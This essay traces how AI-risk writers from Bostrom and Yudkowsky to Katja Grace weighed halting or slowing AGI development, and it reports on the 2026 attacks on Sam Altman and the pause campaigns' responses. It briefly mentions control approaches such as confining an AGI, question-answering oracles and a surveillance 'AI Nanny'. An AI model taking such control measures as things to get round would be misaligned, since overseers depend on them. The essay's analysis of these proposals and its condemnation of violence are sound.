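A capability in this sense is broader than a device. Few people travel by airship, but people can cross oceans by air. Bostrom compared research to pouring sand into a box. How people pour determines which corners fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box eventually fills. If governments neglect or forbid the direct route to a capability, general knowledge and instruments keep improving until somebody finds an indirect route or the direct one takes very little effort. Yudkowsky's lone hacker is an example of the direct route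 becoming that easy.

Without the condition that development does not cease, the conjecture would be false, or at least reckless, because a nuclear war or a global tyranny might end research for good. As stated, it implies that the only way to prevent a capability permanently is to stop development as a whole. Someone who accepted the conjecture and wanted nobody ever to build AGI would therefore have to want something close to what Kaczynski wanted. Bostrom had already classed permanent technological arrest as an existential disaster. Since a permanent halt to AI alone would fail on his premises, and stopping all development would be a catastrophe, the remaining option was to influence the order in which technologies arrived.

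But the conjecture sets no date, so it doesn't rule out a long delay. People might obtain a capability in 20 years or in 2,000. Supporters of the 2025 treaty can accept the conjecture in full, because the treaty would last only until developers could build superintelligence safely. Bostrom's sentence supports the claim that nobody can prevent a technology for ever, but not the claim that there is no point in slowing it.

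The conjecture is also very hard to test, because almost any gap in what people can do is compatible with it as long as research continues. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have so far refrained from cloning people, which looks like a counterexample, but a defender can reply that somebody will do it eventually, or that cloning people isn't an important basic capability. The conjecture may well be true, but it's more a considered guess about history than a finding.

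In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down gently and find an adult. But there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and Bostrom thought the chance that all of them would put it down was almost negligible. He therefore treated stopping as the obviously sensible response, but gave up on it because too many people would have to stop. His choice of image suggests that he was not embarrassed to be associated with the idea.

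### Regulation, and a machine to enforce delay

James Hughes, who called his opponents "bioLuddites", preferred regulation in his 2001 essay "Relinquishment or Regulation". He returned to the subject after the ETC Group, a watchdog that campaigns on new technologies, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety issues were settled. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits Joy's essay with introducing many such groups to dangers that futurists had been warning about for decades. By then, a transhumanist who proposed a moratorium would have been agreeing with organised opponents.

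Hughes applied the same preference to AI in a talk that year, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which he and Bostrom had founded. He thought self-willed machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within about fifty years. He wanted designers to give them the capacity to recognise human sentience and perhaps feel empathy for it. He also wanted governments and security firms to develop detectors and countermeasures, building on the networks that already fought computer viruses. These measures would police dangerous machines once they existed, without restricting the research, and would work only if those enforcing them could keep up with a machine more intelligent than themselves.

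Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI, came closer to endorsing a halt. In 2011 he described an "AI Nanny" that would hold back the Singularity for a while and give people time to decide what kind they wanted. He concluded that people probably could build one, but left open whether they should. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a Nanny with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It might delay the Singularity until people understood how to bring it about well, or prevent it permanently.

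Goertzel agreed with the common objection that people can't enforce a ban, and he doubted that Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment would work without a machine to enforce it. He proposed a machine that would enforce the ban, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and give up power within 200 years. People would therefore lose fewer of the benefits that More and Kurzweil had accused Joy of throwing away.

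The obvious objection is that a machine that watched the whole world could lead to tyranny, since it would be far more intrusive than Joy's inspectors and its designers might keep control of it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Singularity Institute, raised a technical objection, which LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises. To make a safe nanny, programmers would have to solve most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI, and they would then have much less need of a delay.

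Goertzel did not want to slow AGI research. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee Friendliness. They denied that this left only two choices, "throttling AGI development" and plunging ahead recklessly, and looked for ways to improve the odds while the research continued. Goertzel had a personal stake in that conclusion, because a halt would have stopped his own work.

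Goertzel's AI Nanny proposal counts against the theory that these writers avoided a halt because it sounded extreme. In an academic journal, he proposed global surveillance by a machine that might forbid superintelligence permanently. But it was also a technologist's proposal, since it involved building a fairly powerful AI to stop people from building more powerful ones. This let him discuss a halt without siding with violent opponents of technology.

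*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey that a physics journal first put online in December 2014, brought together most of the proposals made by then, from ignoring the problem to banning AGI entirely. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They considered regulation one of the most promising medium-term responses, along with merging with machines, confining an AGI to limit its effect on the outside world, and building an "Oracle" that only answered questions. They didn't consider relinquishment viable because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had permanently given up.

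"For good" is again a demanding standard. Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection has less force against a 30-year pause, which would need only a 30-year precedent. They also cited many researchers who expected AGI within twenty to a hundred years. On the longer estimates, a pause in 2014 would have come when the work had barely begun.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's outline of the danger includes a drift into dependence on machines much like the one Kaczynski described, but they don't mention him there. They may have left him out from tact, but the idea was already common enough that nobody needed to get it from him. The same applies to Kulveit and colleagues, who also didn't mention him ten years later.

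### LessWrong's rule on discussing violence

In December 2012 Yudkowsky proposed a new rule for LessWrong, the discussion site he had started in 2009, where many people first read about AI risk. The rule would let moderators delete any post or comment that advocated or "asked about" violence against sufficiently identifiable real people or groups. He exempted aliens and the people on trolley tracks in philosophers' examples. Moderators would also be able to delete replies that repeated enough detail for readers to picture the violence.

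He gave three reasons: talking about such violence made it more likely, it made the site look bad, and many other message boards had similar rules without coming to harm.

A broader clause covered violations of other laws that the authorities actually enforce against middle-class people, which included kidnapping but not smoking marijuana. Moderators could remove posts about such crimes, first because they made the site "look bad", and also because anyone who discusses a planned crime on the internet "fails forever as a criminal". Yudkowsky added that even if some conspiracy were a good idea, talking about it online would do more harm than good.

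Readers who replied in *New censorship against hypothetical violence* noticed the emphasis on appearances. One didn't necessarily object to the rule but was troubled that Yudkowsky gave no better reason than public relations. Another said that a small planned donation to the Singularity Institute was now in doubt. A third thought the worst likely result of careless talk was putting off donors, since it must already be hard to raise money for a "fanfic-writing apocalypse cult" without adding the word "violent". Others supported the rule, or pointed out that needing such a rule might make outsiders think the site had a problem with violence.

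Yudkowsky said a recent post had prompted the proposal but did not link to it. One reader agreed that the post had openly advocated violence against specific people, but thought the rule went too far and expected its looser parts to discourage fringe discussions that might be useful.

The rule is a rare contemporary document in which a leading writer on AI risk names reputation as a reason to limit what people say. But it restricted talk about violence and crime. Its wording did not cover campaigns for a law or treaty against AGI, and it did not mention Luddites or Kaczynski. A site can also have good reasons unrelated to technology for refusing to host discussions of murder.

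In one exchange that came closer to AI, a reader asked whether the rule would apply to a hypothetical bombing of Intel, the chip maker, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern had discussed. Gwern had been exploring how the progress of computing might slow down, and chip factories are an obvious weak point because they are few and very expensive. Their small number would also make it far easier to restrict AI lawfully, through a treaty regulating chips. If writers avoided the subject because they associated it with bombing factories, they may have missed evidence that a peaceful restriction was more practical than Yudkowsky had thought in 2001. That would be a harm of some significance, but this is a guess, and the replies don't show that anybody dropped the subject.

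### Why they rejected a halt

All these writers doubted that a halt would work, which is enough to explain why they didn't campaign for one, without assuming that they feared being associated with Kaczynski. Critics with no interest in AI risk also thought Joy's plan was impractical. Still, the writers may have sincerely believed a halt would fail without examining that belief closely.

Yudkowsky seems not to have checked very hard whether relinquishment was impossible. He rejected it in about three pages of a work more than 200 pages long. Most of the rest concerned how to build a Friendly AI, although nobody knew how to do that either. He saw the technical problem as a reason to found an institute, but gave up on the political problem because it was hard. Even a very unlikely halt could have been worth pursuing. If it had even one chance in a hundred of preventing the death of everyone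 alive, it would have been worth a few people's careers to find out how to improve those odds.

Stigma could have produced this imbalance. If everyone a writer respects regards a proposal as something for Luddites, he may accept the first good argument against it and never look for a reply. The Extropians had attacked Joy with enthusiasm, and Yudkowsky wrote for much the same audience. Relinquishment was disreputable among transhumanists, but it was fairly normal for them to discuss ideas that outsiders found strange, such as Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence might run the solar system like a computer's operating system. His willingness to voice such ideas therefore doesn't count against this explanation.

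Other explanations fit the texts at least as well. These writers often said they wanted what superintelligence might bring, and several planned to build it. Most were programmers and philosophers, who could reasonably expect to be more useful working on a technical problem than organising a political movement. Some thought AGI might be decades away, and some feared that a ban would favour the least careful developers. Any of these could make a person slow to question the claim that bans don't work. Unlike a fear of resembling Kaczynski, they all appear in the writers' own words or careers.

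That absence is weak evidence about people who kept silent. The recollections that Katja Grace, an AI researcher, and others published from 2022 on are a better source on them. The leading writers disagreed with Joy, and their texts count against the idea that they quietly agreed with him. They would probably have disagreed even if Kaczynski had written nothing.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined why researchers so readily believe that restricting research is futile. He imagined a policymaker who proposes to cut funding for a dangerous field, and scientists who object that the cut is useless because somebody elsewhere will do the work anyway. Hardly anyone makes the same argument when a government offers more money, although that work could equally be left to researchers abroad. Bostrom thought one plausible explanation was self-serving bias, since researchers are tempted by almost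 any argument that supports their funding. He also suggested that national self-interest might justify the double standard, because a country gains from doing the research at home. He did not suggest that scientists feared being called Luddites.

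## First-hand accounts from 2022 of why slowing AI was avoided

In 2022 several people who feared AI began asking why they and their colleagues had given so little thought to slowing it down. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI might develop, wrote the fullest answer that December. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) opens with a comic dialogue about her own community. Some people set out to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" and give up after a decade and a half. Others ask whether they should now try to stop people from building dangerous AI. The first group answers that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they may be arrogant but "aren't delusional".

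Grace thought her colleagues were holding the two projects to different standards of ambition, much as Yudkowsky had in 2001. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was a good idea, but she wasn't campaigning for a halt. She mainly wanted people to think about the idea before dismissing it. She used "slowing" broadly, to include cutting funds, moving researchers to safer topics, and halting some kinds of work until they were known to be safe.

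Grace acknowledged that people did discuss some of these measures under other names, such as "differential progress". She suspected that they were "wincing" at the plain words "slow down AI", which would be a mild kind of self-censorship, like opening with "I'm not a Luddite, but…". She admitted that this might be unfair, because people can also use a different name when they have a somewhat different idea in mind.

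### Arms races, coordination and friends

Grace begins with other people's arguments, taking the first three from *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), a post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was read by many people worried about AI. In her summary, Alexander feared that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so that reckless ones would build advanced AI first. He thought it would be very hard to coordinate the whole world to prevent this. He also thought that campaigning against AI developers would betray good friends of the AI safety community, whose friendship helped get safety taken seriously inside the companies. When an interviewer presented Grace as an opponent of Alexander's view, Alexander wrote that he wasn't sure she was one.

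Grace had heard many other objections. Some people thought that a slowdown would only postpone their deaths by a few years, that nobody could convince AI professors of the danger, or that regulators would know too little to write good rules. Others thought that fast progress might be safer, or that AI would protect people from other catastrophes. Several of these reasons had been in print well before 2015. Yudkowsky was still arguing in 2022 that a slowdown would only delay disaster, writing that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

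The arms race is the most important of these arguments, and Grace tests it with some simple games. Two players each have ten units and decide whether to build an AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything. Her rules give these results for one player:

| | No risk of extinction | 50% risk | Certain extinction |
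|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building AI carries no risk of extinction, a player should build it regardless of what its rival does, and if building it is certain to cause extinction, the player should never build it. If the risk is 50 per cent, a player should do the same as its rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

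On these numbers, mutual restraint is stable only when the risk of extinction is above 45 per cent. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put that risk at 5 to 10 per cent. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing the race, and Grace says she made the numbers up. If extinction is a hundred times as bad as losing, restraint becomes stable at a risk of just under 1 per cent. However bad extinction is, a player certain the rival will build should still build unless the risk is above 90 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can persuade each other to stop, as Alexander's worry about coordination implies. It was a respectable reason to hesitate, even for people who had no fear of looking like Luddites.

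The argument about friendship is closer to a concern about harm from association. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought that regulation to slow AGI would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He added that the attempt would make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

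This is better evidence than a recollection because Byrnes gave his reason for opposing a policy at the time he opposed it. He explicitly feared the "Luddite" label, but it comes fourth in a string of insults, and he was worried about the opinion of AI researchers, whose cooperation he wanted, rather than the public's. He also expected the policy to fail, so the quotation doesn't show that he would have supported it if the label hadn't existed.

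Grace replied that many AI researchers thought their work might be dangerous and presumably did not want to destroy the world, so asking them to be cautious was hardly a betrayal. Researchers might still punish people who asked, but she wanted her colleagues to describe their reluctance as fear of punishment, not as a moral duty. She added that even if the safety community had to stay friendly with AI companies, plenty of people outside it could campaign for a slowdown.

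### Luddism and terrorism among the motives

After these arguments, Grace lists eight motives that she calls "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly". The first is the hope that AI will arrive in time to save its supporters from dying of old age. The second is that people who deeply appreciate what technology has done for humanity can find it "painful to be superficially on the side of Luddism". The third and fourth are the fascination of building a mind and the discomfort of obstructing someone else's project. The fifth is that talk of slowing AGI makes people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, which "understandably encourages dropping the thought as soon as possible".

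The remaining motives include treating any temporary delay as worthless and assuming that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of. Grace doesn't rank the eight motives or say how many people expressed each. She included any that had come up at least once in conversation or that seemed to her to be present. She describes her view of the AI safety community as a "one-person window", expects that people elsewhere had different experiences, and isn't sure that the whole list explains why slowing AI was neglected.

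These accounts are one insider's impressions of her friends and colleagues, formed over many months of arguing with them. She was well placed to notice when they shied away from the idea of slowing AI. But she was also trying to change their minds, and people naturally look for poor motives behind opinions they think are mistaken. A survey could have shown how common each motive was, but she didn't conduct one on this subject. She also couldn't easily learn about people who had dropped the idea years earlier and never mentioned it.

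Her remark about Luddism also describes people who love technology and feel pain at opposing it, even when nobody else knows. This is slightly different from fearing for one's reputation. The pain might be just as strong in an anonymous survey, so comparing anonymous answers with public ones could miss it.

The remark about terrorism comes closer to Kaczynski, but Grace never mentions him. People who hear "stop AGI" may think of him, of a film in which somebody blows up a laboratory, or simply of the most direct way to stop anything. Her testimony supports the claim that people thought of violence and were put off, but it doesn't show that they thought of it because of Kaczynski.

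### Grace's replies

Grace lists some less dramatic ways to slow AI under the heading "Restraint is not terrorism, usually". People can decline to work on it or invest in it, and try to persuade others to do the same. They can make films about the danger, discuss it on television, organise worried researchers, or move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones. Governments can limit the supply of chips. Laboratories can publish less, as Leo Szilard and other physicists did in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

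Grace's list shows that slowing AI doesn't have to involve terrorism, though it's less clear that everything on the list counts as slowing AI. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Grace the next day that her examples seemed very different in nature, and that he and his colleagues wouldn't count all of them. The mild items are easy to accept partly because they require so little. A treaty limiting chips would need inspectors and penalties, which isn't terrorism but is much more coercive than declining a job.

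Grace also argues that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that people appear to have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

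The vaccine example shows that governments can hold back even a very useful technology, but it would alarm anyone who already distrusts regulators. If caution about a vaccine may have led to millions of deaths, someone who loves technology has a reason to dislike restriction that is unrelated to image. Grace calls some of this caution "probably-excessive". Her examples support her argument that restraint is possible better than they support the idea that people usually restrain the right things.

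Human genetic engineering is her most useful case. She notes that most countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. This counts against the view that nations always race for an advantage. But a scientist in China edited the genes of babies anyway, and the authorities later imprisoned him. A breach punished only afterwards would matter far more with AI, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001.

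Grace has two decent answers to this. The first is that even a temporary slowdown is worth having, because each year of delay gives eight billion people another year to do safety research, change their minds or reach an agreement. The second is that an AI likely to kill its makers is not a valuable technology. People need no treaty to stop them from eating sand, because almost nobody wants to, and she thinks good information about AI might make people similarly unwilling to build a dangerous one. That would persuade a developer who thought death nearly certain, but not one who thought the risk was 5 per cent and the prize enormous.

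Her reply about Luddism is that "Technological choice is not luddism". She argues that some technologies are better than others, and that a good future should contain the better ones. If AGI is highly likely to destroy the world, opposing it is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste, which a German company sold in the 1940s.

The logic is hard to fault, and it relies on the ordinary distinction between selective and wholesale opposition. But it depends on AGI being as bad as Grace supposes. Some of her readers hoped AGI would cure ageing, so giving it up would feel like a much greater loss than giving up toothpaste. The reply may also have told people something they already knew. Those who found it painful to be "superficially" on the side of Luddism presumably felt that way despite understanding that they weren't really on its side.

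A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Let's think about slowing down AI* had "seen the argument made" that slowing AI is Luddism, or at least seen people rely on it as a rule of thumb, and appreciated Grace's answer. This is a second report of the argument, although the reader didn't say that it had kept anyone quiet. Grace's impression was that people tended to move towards her views as she argued with them. If so, their aversion to slowing AI can't have been very deep.

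### The claim of a taboo

Grace's eighth motive was a "quasi-taboo", a term she took from the LessWrong user "lc". In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that he expected humanity to fail at alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* suggested that his institute could have kept working on alignment while telling everyone else to try something different. In *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, lc proposed persuading leading AGI researchers to stop.

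The post begins with Israel's efforts to delay an Iranian nuclear weapon. Besides building missile defences, Israel encourages sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. In lc's view, every day of delay was a gain for Israelis. Many LessWrong readers thought AGI would be far worse than an Iranian bomb. Yet lc had learned "informally" that this kind of strategy was nearly taboo among them, and that people who devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe spent little time on outreach or nonviolent resistance aimed at researchers at DeepMind.

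As an example, lc described a visit to the online chat of EleutherAI, a collective that builds and releases language models. After about an hour of polite argument, some members admitted that publishing one of their technical posts had been a bad idea. The group later did more safety research, and lc thought the conversation had probably helped.

One commenter denied that there was a taboo, having discussed such ideas with various people for five years. Someone, evidently lc, replied with an apology, accepting that "taboo" was the wrong word but saying that raising the subject had met "a lot of weird resistance". The post now has "quasi-taboo" where the commenter quoted "taboo", so lc seems to have softened it afterwards. Another reader felt inhibited even when thinking about the subject, and compared the feeling to a shop clerk asking about a large purchase of canned food very early in the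 pandemic. A third thought the idea was obvious, felt no inhibition about discussing it, and was surprised that so few people did.

The commenter who denied the taboo had for years argued against calling for bans. Their reasoning was that governments were struggling to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists were nearly unanimous, and that the only acknowledged experts on AGI worked in the industry. Advocates therefore needed to win over the industry, which meant not antagonising it, "so don't call for bans, at least not yet". The commenter changed position partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 instead of 2040.

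This commenter took restriction seriously but advised others to keep quiet about it because of how it would look. The theory of association cost predicts nearly the same silence, but the feared audience was again the AI industry, and the comment doesn't mention Luddites or Kaczynski. Another commenter said that groups working on AI policy had a similar reason. They hoped to become the experts whom governments would trust in an emergency, and might lose that trust if they had been "causing trouble with grassroots advocacy".

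The association with Kaczynski appeared elsewhere in the comments. One reader felt that lc had independently reached some of the conclusions of the Unabomber's manifesto. Another hadn't realised that the LessWrong position was one of "AI Luddites" but supposed it made sense. A third asked people not to harm AI researchers the way Israel had allegedly harmed Iranian scientists. The proposal was for peaceful persuasion, but lc compared it to a campaign of sabotage, and a gentler comparison could have avoided some of these reactions. Still, they were passing remarks in a long discussion that was mostly about whether the plan would work.

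The votes also suggest that any taboo was weak by then. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, an index of posts on the subject, lists lc's post with a score of 675 and Grace's essay with 549. Those totals include votes from later years, when opinion had shifted. But one commenter had already noticed that most readers seemed to agree with the post, and wondered whether the consensus against such ideas was real or people had just been signalling it to one another. People can avoid a subject for a long time because each wrongly believes that everyone else disapproves of discussing it, and one popular post can be enough to change that.

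### A defence of the hesitation

About a year and a half after reading a draft of Grace's essay, a reviewer called it one of the most important posts of 2022 and said most of its arguments were good. But the reviewer had been very hesitant about the draft at first, and still thought there was something important behind that hesitation. The reviewer believed that technological progress had been the main cause of humanity's success, and that this should create a strong presumption against stopping almost any technology.

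The reviewer had since watched people campaign to slow AI with arguments about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. Accepting those arguments would mean opposing a large share of all technology. The reviewer was tempted to join forces with the people making them, and thought this was probably sensible, but found it hard to be in an alliance without starting to confuse the allies' beliefs with one's own.

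Arguing for a slowdown on Luddite premises could lead to the wrong law, which is a better reason to avoid Luddites than embarrassment. For someone who hopes to live to 200 and fears only extinction, a law written to protect illustrators' jobs might do nothing about superintelligence. Some of what Grace heard as pain at being "superficially" on the wrong side may have been this worry, badly expressed. It would have been a poor reason not to think about slowing AI at all, but a fairly good reason to be careful about how to argue for it.

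*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, written soon after Grace's essay by someone sympathetic to many of her arguments, responds to friends who wanted to ally with people opposing AI to protect workers' incomes. Its writer didn't mind saying "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason", but feared that some people intended a much closer alliance. A reader objected that almost any rule that makes AI research more expensive, including strict copyright rules for image generators, will also slow the risky kind. At least in this small circle, some people who feared AI were by then more interested in getting the neo-Luddites' help than worried about being associated with them.

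Another reviewer of Grace's essay recalled a July 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky about using stigma to discourage dangerous research. The reviewer had wished that people could make it "really cringe" to do such research, and remembered Yudkowsky answering that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reviewer later came to disagree, because genetically engineering people could easily have become a glamorous profession, but most scientists find it embarrassing.

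## The 2026 attacks and the campaigns to pause AI

Grace wrote in 2022 that talk of slowing AI made people think of terrorism. At the time, the worry was mostly about what people might imagine. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a man who had written about humanity's "impending extinction" of trying to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Campaigners for a pause then had to answer for someone who shared their main fear and had posted in their online forums.

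### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

The federal *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which relies on an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw an incendiary device at Altman's property in San Francisco early on 10 April and set fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

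Police also found a document that Moreno-Gama had apparently written. In it he said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. He also named executives and investors in AI companies. A separate part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", was about the danger of AI. Villalobos only had to show probable cause for an arrest, and left out facts that weren't needed for that.

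Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices and carries up to 10. In state court, San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The alleged victims were Altman and a security guard. El Nuevo Día's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reported in May that the state charges carry between 19 years and life and that the authorities hadn't said whether Altman was at home.

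FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* said federal authorities had labelled the attack domestic terrorism. But US Attorney Craig Missakian said in his office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that prosecutors would treat it as terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Neither federal charge was for terrorism.

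Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May.

On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets a defendant receive treatment instead of a trial. Ward told reporters that the defence wasn't pursuing this for the time being. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors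 would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet decided what Moreno-Gama did or why.

Ward also described him as a kind, hard-working man who had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger AI poses to humanity. The prosecution and the defence therefore seem to agree that he feared AI, but they disagree about whether he meant to kill anyone and how much his illness explains. If the court accepts that he was psychotic, his actions would be poor evidence of how the same fear affects people who are well. The fear would still be relevant, because an illness can change how someone acts on a belief he shares with thousands of healthy people.

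### His links with PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development so that safety measures can catch up. In the CNN report *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Duffy writes that the group confirmed Moreno-Gama had posted on its public Discord server in the weeks before the attack. FOX 11 Los Angeles placed his activity there two years earlier. He may have posted at both times. PauseAI disavowed the attack and said he wasn't a formal member. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said the group exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path" and that the attack was the opposite of everything it stood for.

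Stop AI, a separate group that wants to end advanced AI development, said Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum earlier in the year, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" By the group's account, he stopped posting after being told that it would. Stop AI said in the same statement that it had always adhered to nonviolent activism and that it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before. The group was evidently willing to enforce its rule against its own founders, but their statements are hard to reconcile with its claim that it had always adhered to nonviolence.

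These links are slight. A man posted on two public forums and was warned on one that talk of violence would get him banned. The accounts come from the groups themselves, which had every reason to play down the connection, but neither the FBI agent nor the prosecutors' press release alleged that any organisation helped him. Stop AI's ban kept the talk off its forum, much as Yudkowsky had intended his 2012 rule to do for LessWrong. It couldn't change what the man was thinking, and moderators who ban someone also lose the chance to argue with him.

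Fournes told Duffy he was worried that attacks could make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. Campaigners in the earlier cases rarely described this harm by association so clearly while they were facing it. He still said PauseAI would "double down" on peaceful, lawful advocacy, partly because darker movements might otherwise take its place.

The violent figure people mentioned in 2026 was usually someone other than Kaczynski. Moreno-Gama had talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of a health insurance company. One of those who cheered the attack online also compared Moreno-Gama to Mangione. Neither Duffy nor Villalobos mentions Kaczynski. If association with an extremist now hurts advocates of a pause, the extremist may well be a much more recent one.

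### Violence with other motives

Three days before the attack on Altman's home, according to Duffy, somebody fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "no data centers". A data centre had just been approved in Gibson's district. If the note is sincere, the shooter objected to a building, perhaps because of its noise, electricity use or effect on the neighbourhood. People object to power stations and motorways for similar reasons. The shooter may never have thought about extinction, and a treaty against superintelligence that still allowed the data centre would not have satisfied them.

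In early April Italian police arrested a 25-year-old political science student in Rome who, according to investigators, took Kaczynski as a model. RTL 102.5's *Arrestato a Teramo anarchico che ispirandosi a Unabomber dava isruzioni su instagram* (2026) reports that he ran an Instagram account with more than 20,000 followers. Prosecutors accused him of giving instruction for terrorism and glorifying crime, and said he wanted to destroy technological society and return to a primitive state. As described, his views oppose all technology, and he would presumably have held them without AI. He had been arrested but not convicted, and the description of his beliefs comes from the people prosecuting him.

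Barr (2026) reported in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the first attack. Because Altman is famous, the shooting is not evidence of any particular opinion about AI.

The people allegedly involved in these events wanted different things, though newspapers can reasonably report the events together as a wave of hostility to AI. Moreno-Gama had written about extinction, the person in Indianapolis apparently wanted to stop a local building project, and the student in Rome supposedly wanted to be rid of industrial society. The people who cheered the attack on Altman also had mixed reasons. One user of an anti-AI forum complained that AI was turning "what it means to be human" into a commodity, which is closer to McKibben's objection than to Yudkowsky's.

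### The dispute over rhetoric

In a blog post after the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, was blunter, telling the *San Francisco Standard* that some criticism of AI was not necessarily responsible and that spreading such ideas had consequences. He thought the company had to persuade people that AI would be very good for them and their families.

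Jason Wolfe, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, objected publicly two days later. He called the violence terrible and unjustified, and conceded that a few bad actors might have encouraged it. But he thought it was bad for public debate "to lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and to suggest that they shouldn't express their concerns. He wanted the company to earn trust by being honest about the risks.

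Wolfe then read Lehane's full remarks and changed his mind. He wrote that Lehane had clearly said OpenAI's claims about benefits should be honest and objective, and that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions. The disagreement inside OpenAI was therefore smaller than the first headlines suggested, and it's a weak example of a company using an attack to silence its critics. Tony Snow's 1995 comparison of Al Gore to the Unabomber was much cruder.

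Lehane's claim about consequences is probably true in a limited sense. If enough people hear that a company is about to kill everybody, one of them may act on it, especially if he is ill. A writer should count this among the harms a warning can do and choose words accordingly. It matters whether he writes that a line of research is too dangerous to continue or that certain named people are murderers.

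But a warning can be dangerous and still be correct. Suppose an engineer finds that a dam is likely to burst. She should publish her findings even though someone who hears about them might assault the dam's owner. Lehane's point is a reason to phrase warnings carefully, but it has no bearing on whether AI is safe. It also applies to his own industry, because technology executives have issued stark warnings too, as Duffy notes.

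Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported in July that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This is plausible, because a frightened person who hears that nothing can stop AI may conclude that voting and campaigning are useless. But the people promoting AI weren't the only ones saying this, since writers who feared AI had long argued that no ban could work. If despair about lawful action leads to violence, campaigns like PauseAI's might reduce that violence by giving people something lawful to try.

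### Whether belief in extinction risk justifies violence

Critics of the AI safety movement can make a stronger argument than Lehane's. They say that anyone who really believes a few companies are about to kill eight billion people should think it right to attack those companies, so a person who claims to believe this either doesn't or is committed to violence.

Yudkowsky's reply, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), first appeared on LessWrong on 13 April, three days after the attack and the same day prosecutors announced the federal charges. It begins with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who traced all tax revenue back to a gun at somebody's head. As a boy, Yudkowsky took this to mean that government is violence and rests on violence. He still takes the point seriously but now thinks there is an important distinction between "two different shapes of violence". He expects other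 libertarians to roll their eyes at this distinction.

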